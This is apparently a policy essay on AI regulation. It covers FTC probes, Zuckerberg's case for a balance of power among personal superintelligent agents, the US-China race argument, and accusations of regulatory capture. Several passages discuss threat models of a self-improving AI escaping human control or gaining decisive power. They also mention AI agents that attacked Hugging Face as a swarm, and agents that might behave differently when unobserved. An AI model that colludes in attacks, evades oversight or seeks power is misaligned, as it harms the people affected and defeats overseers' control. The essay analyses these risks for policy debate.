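The best evidence for relying on existing law comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly sought records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs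 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) explains that the agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

Officials can compel AI companies to answer questions under existing law, and the companies take this seriously. However, the FTC started investigating after things had gone wrong, and its power comes from a consumer protection law. It can punish a company more easily for misleading people about its safeguards than for having weak ones, so a company that promises little is safer from the FTC than one that promises a lot and falls short. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. None of these powers requires a developer to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

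### Superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg makes a more original argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. People want different things, he writes, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. He therefore relies on a balance of power rather than on researchers perfecting one trustworthy system. If everyone has a superintelligent agent that pursues that person's goals, he argues, people will check one another as they do in markets and democracies.

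He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better lawyers than the other.

This is persuasive largely because of the courtroom, where both sides have to follow the same rules and wait their turn, and a judge decides. Equal access also may not mean equal power. Zuckerberg plans a free version for everyone and an auction for extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer.

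Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair flaws in their own systems. He points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after it was attacked. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who is otherwise critical of Zuckerberg, told Chan and Ortutay that he was right about the importance of open-source AI for defence.

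Attackers have a big advantage because they need only one way in. If an organisation runs 1,000 systems and each is 99.9% likely to be secure, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of them isn't. But defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and once they repair a flaw it stays repaired. Defenders may well win in the long run, especially if AI can prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind. Until then, hospitals and small businesses with old software will be easy targets. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and to $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

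Zuckerberg seems to accept that defenders need a head start. He proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can secure critical systems before the public gets the models. It's a good proposal, but it implies that safety depends on who gets the technology first as well as on how many people eventually have it.

The balance between attack and defence differs a great deal from one field to another:

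| | What an attacker needs | What defenders need | Likely result if everyone has the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | A better argument | An equally good argument and a fair judge | Fairer trials, unless one side buys more computing power |
| Software | One flaw | Repairs to every important system | More break-ins at first, perhaps fewer later |
| Engineered disease | One successful release | Detection, treatment and vaccines for whole populations | More danger for a long time |
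| Self-improving AI | A lead that keeps growing | Rivals that can catch up | Little protection if the lead grows quickly |

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology, which is the hardest case for him. He writes that it calls for humility because there are few precedents. Criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples started to appear.

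Controlling materials is sensible whatever one thinks of open AI. But some attackers have motives other than money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, partly for lack of skill, before it killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. A superintelligent assistant could supply that skill. Defence would remain slow even with excellent AI, because people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took a record time of about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval in Western countries.

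Waiting for examples of harm is also a poor plan when developers can't withdraw the technology after releasing it. On the day the essay came out, Meta released an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. Once people have copied such a model, a company that changes its mind can only make the next one safer.

Zuckerberg hopes that the threat from AI itself will be limited by many agents with different goals, from several labs with different values, keeping one another in check. How well this works depends on whether they fail independently. If three labs' models each have a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that all three have one is 0.1% if the faults are unrelated. If the labs use similar methods and make the same mistake, it could be close to 10%. A billion agents running copies of one model are even less independent, however different their owners. The agents that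 attacked Hugging Face worked together as a swarm, and none of them stopped the others.

He also argues that if billions of people trust their agents with sensitive tasks, labs will by definition have solved alignment. This doesn't follow. Billions of people use social media, but that doesn't show that it serves their interests. People can judge whether an agent is useful and polite, but they can't see how it would behave with much more power or when nobody is checking.

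Zuckerberg's account of self-improving AI poses the biggest problem for his own theory. He believes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't let it use substantial computing power to do so will fall behind. He supposes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. A system with just over 1% of the world's computing power would then match all the rest combined, and could become the single superintelligence he fears.

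Zuckerberg answers that labs should devote the significant majority of their computing power to people's own goals. In September he repeated this commitment for Meta and urged other labs to follow. But on his own figures, a majority isn't enough. If 80% of the hardware serves people and 20% serves a system that uses it 100 times as efficiently, that system has 25 times as much effective computing power as everyone else. The balance holds only if people quickly get the same improvements. Zuckerberg says companies now copy each other's innovations within months, but months could be too long if the leading system is using its advantage to improve itself.

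Zuckerberg writes that labs should watch AI systems that improve themselves carefully, and coordinate if they see any indication of harmful behaviour. A month later, ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) described him as leaving safety to each company. Even if the summer's incidents weren't cases of AI improving itself, as he might reply, Amodei had just reported that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. It is fair to ask what indication would lead Zuckerberg to coordinate.

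Despite these problems, he is right to fear a world in which a few people control superintelligence. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Anyone who wants to keep powerful models from the public has to explain who will hold them and who will supervise the holders.

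Labs have options between keeping a model secret and letting everyone download it. They can let people use a model over the internet while keeping control of it, so that they can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Zuckerberg wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI, but he also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what anyone is doing, and it will be hard to deliver both. Selling access also leaves the company with a great deal of power, so this option needs outside supervision to address Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power.

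Zuckerberg considers it most dangerous for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself. Customers and competitors cannot examine such a model, but an inspector inside the company could. Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them, although he controls the votes that elect those directors. He suggests that an industry-wide version of this process would be helpful, which is close to what Amodei is asking for.

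## The argument that slowing down lets China win

Someone can believe every warning about AI and still oppose a slowdown, because China may not slow down too. On this view, dangerous AI would still be built if America held back, and an authoritarian government could build it first. Leading figures in both American parties want to stay ahead of China, though Democrats have more often argued that good rules would help.

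### What the companies told Washington

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) replied that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It counted US states' AI laws among China's advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from those laws in return for voluntary cooperation on testing and security.

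Google (2025) made a similar case in its submission, writing that America's lead "is not assured" and that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It also asked the government to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies wanted different things. Anthropic, for example, wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly. But Anthropic also used the race argument. In 2023, three years before he called for pacing, Amodei told the Senate that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

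Zuckerberg has used the argument the longest. His notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* (2026) reports his warning that America could lose its lead unless it builds power plants and data centres faster. If a two-month lead is as valuable as he says, even a short pause could give up a significant advantage.

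OpenAI also used the argument to ask for the right to train on copyrighted material, and for export rules that would open more markets to American AI. The argument may hold for some of these requests but not others.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets out what has to be true for the argument to justify giving up safety rules. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, identifies three assumptions:

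- A lead in AI lasts, so that rivals can't quickly erase it.
- Regulation slows progress enough to matter in the race.
- Getting there first without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one, but thirteen months later the lead had shrunk to 1.7%. With scores of around 1,300 points, this means that voters preferred the American model about 65 times in 100 at first and about 53 times in 100 later.

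Chinese models caught up on standard exams too. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Exams like this exaggerate the change, because two models that both get most of the answers right can't have very different scores.

If the gap on Chatbot Arena had kept closing at the same rate, China would have caught up by about May 2025. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, but they are still some months behind the best American ones. American developers also have stronger models they haven't released. Abiri was right that the lead is months, not years, but it has lasted longer than one would expect from his figures.

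He gives several reasons why rivals can follow so closely. Researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and developers publish many of their models. Costs also fall quickly. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $30 million in three years. OpenAI told the government that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

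American export controls on chips haven't prevented China from developing competitive models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with those controls. Training the model cost about $6 million, though the whole project probably cost far more.

Believers in the dominance doctrine reply that even a small lead will become decisive once AI does most AI research. The table assumes that China stays six months behind America, and shows how much more research America's AI could do than China's at any moment, depending on how fast both are improving.

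| Time for AI's research ability to double | America's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

So a country can gain an overwhelming advantage without a longer lead if progress becomes fast enough. Abiri's evidence can't rule this out, because it comes from a period when people still did most of the research. He accepts that even a year of superiority might be worth the gamble if it brought decisive benefits.

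Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". There is little sign of this yet. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close to one another, although AI already does a growing share of their research.

A decisive lead would also be easy to steal. Anyone who copies the leading model catches up at once, however large the lead. In 2023 an intruder obtained internal details of OpenAI's technology, and Anthropic has said that companies can't yet defend themselves against the most capable state hackers without government help. People who expect a few months' lead to decide the future should therefore want strict security rules for AI companies, even though such rules are a form of regulation.

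### Whether rules slow progress

A safety rule can make American developers lose the race to China only if it delays them long enough to use up their lead. The next table is based on an initial lead of six months and the assumption that only American developers follow the rule.

| Rule | American lead after one year | American lead after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Two-week inspection before each release, while work on the next model continues | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
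| A rule that makes all research 10% slower | 4.8 months | None |
| One-year pause | China leads by 6 months | China leads by 6 months |

An inspection causes a single two-week delay, but slower research adds to the delay every year. The race argument is therefore a good reason to reject a long pause by one country, but not to reject most audits. The table also exaggerates how much of its lead America would lose in a pause, because it assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. Catching up is easier than making new advances, so Chinese developers would probably slow down too if they had no new American models to learn from.

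Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try out new products under supervision, which cut their approval time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a well-organised regulator is faster than a badly organised one, but AI companies care about whether it is faster than having no regulator, which the cases don't show.

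Some of his other evidence is weaker. In a survey he cites, 57% of institutional investors said clear regulation would do most to help a market grow, but that market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also concedes that bad rules can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis of 2008, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

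China itself provides a better test. Since 2023 it has required developers to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months. By March 2025, 346 services had registered, and Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on Chatbot Arena. China's rules were already binding when David Sacks argued in January 2025 that Biden's AI order held American companies back, and that China would obviously never do the same to its own.

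But those rules mostly restrict what public products can output, and a Chinese company can still train a powerful model in private. The government also dropped a general licensing requirement that was in its first draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. So China's experience supports the claim that a country can inspect products and still advance quickly, but it provides little evidence about limits on training.

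The companies have identified a bigger obstacle than safety rules. Google called a possible shortage of new energy the "core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. In a later submission, from October, OpenAI (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, but the difference is still very large. If electricity is what limits American AI, approving power lines faster would do more to preserve the American lead than cancelling safety tests.

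### Whether winning would make anyone safer

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control.

At most one country can win the contest over AI, so America could lose it. OpenAI itself lists the ability to gather money, energy and talent quickly among China's strengths. America is ahead now, so it has a lot to lose from a contest in which the Chinese state commits everything it has.

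A race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government that fears a sudden attack may let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side may overestimate its own strength. A country that expected its rival's AI to become able to find its submarines or stop its missiles might attack before that happened. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to the existing danger of war over the island.

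There are good reasons to doubt that a country would attack first. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over a data centre. But these doubts also weaken the case for racing. Coming second is much less frightening unless superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else, and that prospect would give a rival a strong motive to prevent it by force.

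The third danger is that the AI escapes human control and nobody wins. A race leaves less time for alignment research and makes countries withhold information from each other that would help them avoid a disaster. It also gives the least cautious developer the most influence. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%.

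Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that America should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A developer six months ahead can stop for four months at the most dangerous point and still finish first, while one level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped at all. Aschenbrenner also hoped that America could use a winning position to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for limits on China's own AI.

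This is a serious argument, and Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later depends on something similar. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Anyone who says America can't slow down for a month now should explain why it could slow down for four months later, when the prize is closer. Aschenbrenner's argument also supports any measure that lengthens America's lead. Better security and tighter chip controls could do that without removing any safeguards.

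Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumes China wouldn't attack before America won, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead for it. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

Sarah Kreps, who studies international politics, makes a different argument for speed in *Racing toward clarity* (2025). She argues that developing artificial general intelligence faster could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among the scholars who think very capable AI could help governments avoid misjudging each other. That would be valuable, since wars often begin when both sides expect to win. Faster development might also shorten the period in which neither side knows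 what the other's AI can do.

A shorter period is safer only if speeding up doesn't raise the yearly risk enough to cancel out the time saved. If the chance of war is 1% a year, ten uncertain years carry a total risk of about 10% and five carry about 5%. But if racing doubles the yearly risk, five years are about as dangerous as ten at the slower pace. Kreps's argument is therefore most convincing for AI that helps governments monitor one another, and least convincing for AI they could use in a surprise attack.

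How much extinction risk is worth accepting to stop China from winning depends partly on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory from 40% to 20%. Someone who considers that outcome half as bad as extinction should accept up to about 10 extra percentage points of extinction risk, while someone who considers it a tenth as bad should accept only about 2.

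The fear behind the higher figure is reasonable, because superintelligence might allow a dictatorship to last forever. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. People in India or Brazil would face the same risk of extinction as Americans, but many would gain much less from an American victory.

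### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

This argument assumes that there is a race. China certainly wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence his company's primary objective.

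A country can want to lead in AI without racing to superintelligence, though. The official summary of a Politburo meeting on AI that Xi led in April 2025 called for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and for its "orderly development". Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Those priorities suit a government that wants AI in factories, hospitals and weapons, whether or not it believes superintelligence is near.

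Investment figures for 2024 also suggest that China is not in an all-out race. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI that year and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. The real difference is smaller, because these figures leave out most of what the Chinese state spends. The United States also had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI, a gap China would presumably try harder to close if it were racing.

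Rendall and colleagues add that China shows little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, which would make little sense if the models were a decisive weapon. By contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body, recommended in 2024 that the US government launch a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first.

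Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined this contrast in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He objects to the story's account of what China is trying to do, but Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that AI could one day allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

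In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues look at technology companies as power brokers between the two countries. Rendall and colleagues draw on both works to argue that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. Companies know more about AI than officials do and benefit from policies that favour competition, so they have the means and motive to exaggerate a foreign threat, though some of them probably believe what they say.

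The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race with China. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Anyone who thinks a two-week inspection would endanger America's lead should worry much more about selling China the hardware it lacks.

Chinese officials have also publicly acknowledged the dangers of AI. In October 2023 the government published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. The next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, though Abiri notes that the declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again. China's representative at the summit insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. In August 2024 Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Chinese views on AI safety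 were changing quickly.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that China has a motive to encourage worry about AI, because a country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down. Xi gave his own warning to the Politburo, however, so it wasn't meant only for foreigners. The bigger weakness is that Beijing makes its decisions in private. Outsiders have to infer its aims from speeches, regulations and spending, and a secret programme might leave few traces in any of them. There is little public evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, but that doesn't rule one out.

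### How a race story can become true

Even if China isn't racing now, an American belief that it is could lead it to start. Suppose officials in Washington become convinced that China is racing, so they cut safety rules, restrict exports and announce that they are seeking "global AI dominance", the phrase in Trump's 2025 order on AI. Officials in Beijing can see these actions but can't be sure of the reasons for them. The safest assumption is that America wants an advantage it could use against China, so they spend more, share less and pay less attention to colleagues who worry about safety. Washington then has real evidence of a Chinese race, which makes the people who predicted it seem right.

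This sequence can happen without anyone lying or acting foolishly. In the two-lab game, a lab that would rather be careful still races if it thinks its rival is less than about 35% likely to be careful. A story that lowers this estimate from 50% to 30% can start a race between two sides that both wanted to avoid one.

Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap". By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few and that America was ahead. The United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand, including their retreat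 in the Cuban missile crisis, but the American build-up made it much harder for them to settle for a small force.

The same process can also slow a race, because visible restraint gives a rival less reason to hurry. Restraint is risky if the rival really is racing, so it makes sense to begin with steps that sacrifice little. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans too. If an American company learns how to keep a superintelligence under control, sharing that knowledge with Chinese developers will make America safer.

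## Who gains from warning about AI and who gains from reassuring

An American company that exaggerates the threat from China can profit from the policies it asks for, and one that exaggerates the threat from AI might too. Huang, Trump, Vance and Sacks have all raised some version of that suspicion about people who want to slow AI down. But Huang sells chips, and developers would buy fewer of them in a slowdown, so people can be just as suspicious of him.

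### The accusations

Huang told CBS that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Hong also quotes him admitting he didn't know what the motives were. Huang infers a hidden motive because he finds the warnings absurd, so anyone who doesn't already share that view has no reason to accept his conclusion.

Trump went further. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him saying that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres. According to Sunil, he also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Trump asked why an industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. That is a good reason to doubt that they were after money, since rules that ruined Anthropic couldn't also give it a monopoly.

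Vance's position is less clear. On the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, he asked why people who say they have built Frankenstein want a world government for AI, and told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) gives the remarks at length. In the same interview, Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's campaign was "not about regulatory capture". So he was probably not accusing Amodei of bad faith when he compared the labs' request to a Trojan horse that week.

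A developer that took his advice to stop would leave the race to its rivals, whereas a law could stop every developer at once. Vance made a better point when he complained that Anthropic's newest models could help hackers while companies couldn't get the tools they wanted to defend themselves. Anthropic could address that criticism by giving more defenders access.

Sacks makes the most specific charge. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Basu adds that in September 2026 Sacks and his co-hosts linked the latest alarm to the growing threat that open-source AI poses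 to Anthropic and OpenAI, since anyone can download and run it without paying them.

In August, the investor Gavin Baker added that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is poor evidence because it is second-hand and his sources are unnamed, but Sacks's charge doesn't depend on it.

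### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. In 40 years the board never approved a new major long-distance airline, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. On routes inside California, where the board had no authority, airlines charged about half as much as on similar routes between states.

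Companies can capture regulators without bribing them, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Officials often depend on companies to explain the technology, and may gradually adopt their view of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies understand it much better than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources.

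Rules can also protect large companies by being expensive to follow. Sacks made this argument on 30 November, after Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reply that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

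The arithmetic supports his argument if the rules apply to every company. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized figure in August, would spend 0.03% of it on compliance. A company with $500 million would spend 4%, and a start-up with $50 million would spend 40% and probably close.

If Anthropic wanted regulatory capture, we would expect it to oppose exemptions for small companies. We would also expect the other big labs to support the same rules, since the rules would protect them too.

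### Who the rules would bind

Anthropic's record mostly goes against both expectations. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to develop, a threshold that exempted nearly every start-up. Amodei still hesitated to support it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes his letter to the governor, in which he wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be surprising if they expected it to protect them from competition.

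A year later Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The Decoder describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed the bill, and mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) replies to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

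That reply is slightly overstated. Smaller companies are exempt from the law's heaviest duties, but any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must still publish some information about it and report serious incidents. This puts little burden on a small start-up, though, because that much computation would cost about $140 million. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, would need about 70 million hours to do it, and this estimate assumes a price of $2 an hour.

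Small companies might still worry that a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover them, because if computing gets a third cheaper every year, the same training run will cost about $41 million after three years. A revenue threshold doesn't have this problem, but it can exempt a rich company that has nothing to sell yet. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up without a product, at $32 billion. A company using safety rules to get rid of such rivals would hardly have suggested that exemption.

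Capture could take other forms that thresholds don't reveal:

- **Open models.** A rule that requires developers to monitor users or withdraw faulty models would effectively ban open models, even from a company as large as Meta. In August Amodei said he wanted rules that leave room for them while addressing their specific risks. Critics can reasonably wait to see the wording.
- **Relief from other laws.** OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it spelled out preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors on which its safety duties would depend. If Congress adopted the first part and never finished the second, OpenAI would end up with fewer rules.
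- **Permission to cooperate.** Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Huang had a similar suspicion when he said that AI companies want relief from existing laws.

These suspicions are more plausible than the suspicion about start-ups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology companies have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones.

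A slower race might also suit the labs commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the labs may be sincere but could also use a slowdown to deal with imbalances that rapid progress has created.

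They may be right about the benefits, but a leader also has a lot to lose from pacing. If only the most advanced models have to wait 90 days, a rival three months behind can catch up. If every model has to wait, the company whose AI contributes most to building its successor loses the most, and that company is likely to be the leader. Anthropic has already accepted some of this loss, since Amodei says it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Such a delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to wait.

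A rule that somewhat favours large companies may still be worth having. Kahn repeats a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few customers would want to abolish the rules.

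### What the other side has at stake

The people who reassure the public have at least as much money at stake. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue. If a slowdown reduced data-centre sales by a tenth, Nvidia would lose almost $11 billion in revenue a quarter.

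Nvidia's biggest customers have made commitments that are hard to reverse. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) counts the future spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years. If AI earns less than they expect, they will still owe much of that money. ABC News reports that share prices slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, because slower construction could reduce demand for chips and building materials.

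Anthropic could gain financially from either warning about AI or reassuring people. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Frightening forecasts could make its products look powerful, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would call them a marketing ploy. But such forecasts also invite regulation, and investors wouldn't normally welcome a promise to grow more slowly. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the motive of personal wealth but not the motive of power.

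Some people also speak against part of their own interest. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Such an oligopoly would make his Anthropic shares more valuable. But he also invests in many smaller technology companies, so he has financial interests on both sides.

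### What they said in 2023, 2025 and 2026

If money determined what people say about AI, their positions would change when their financial interests did. The table compares the public positions of seven companies or their leaders.

| | What it sells | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it | Huang called a takeover "extremely unlikely" and criticised limits on chip sales to China | Huang put the chance of doom by 2030 at 0% and wanted authorities to use existing laws first |
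| Meta | Advertising | An executive, Nick Clegg, said the hype had run ahead of the technology | Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI | Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown and called concentrated power the main danger |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to its models | Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models | Altman told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | Altman backed pacing and shared limits on superintelligence |
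| Anthropic | Access to its models, mostly for businesses | Amodei asked for compulsory testing but opposed a pause | It backed SB 53 and opposed a ban on state AI laws | Amodei asked for pacing and for government power to block models |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and AI | Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI "too important not to regulate" | It complained that policymakers paid too much attention to risks | Hassabis backed Amodei's direction and a global pact to keep humans in control |
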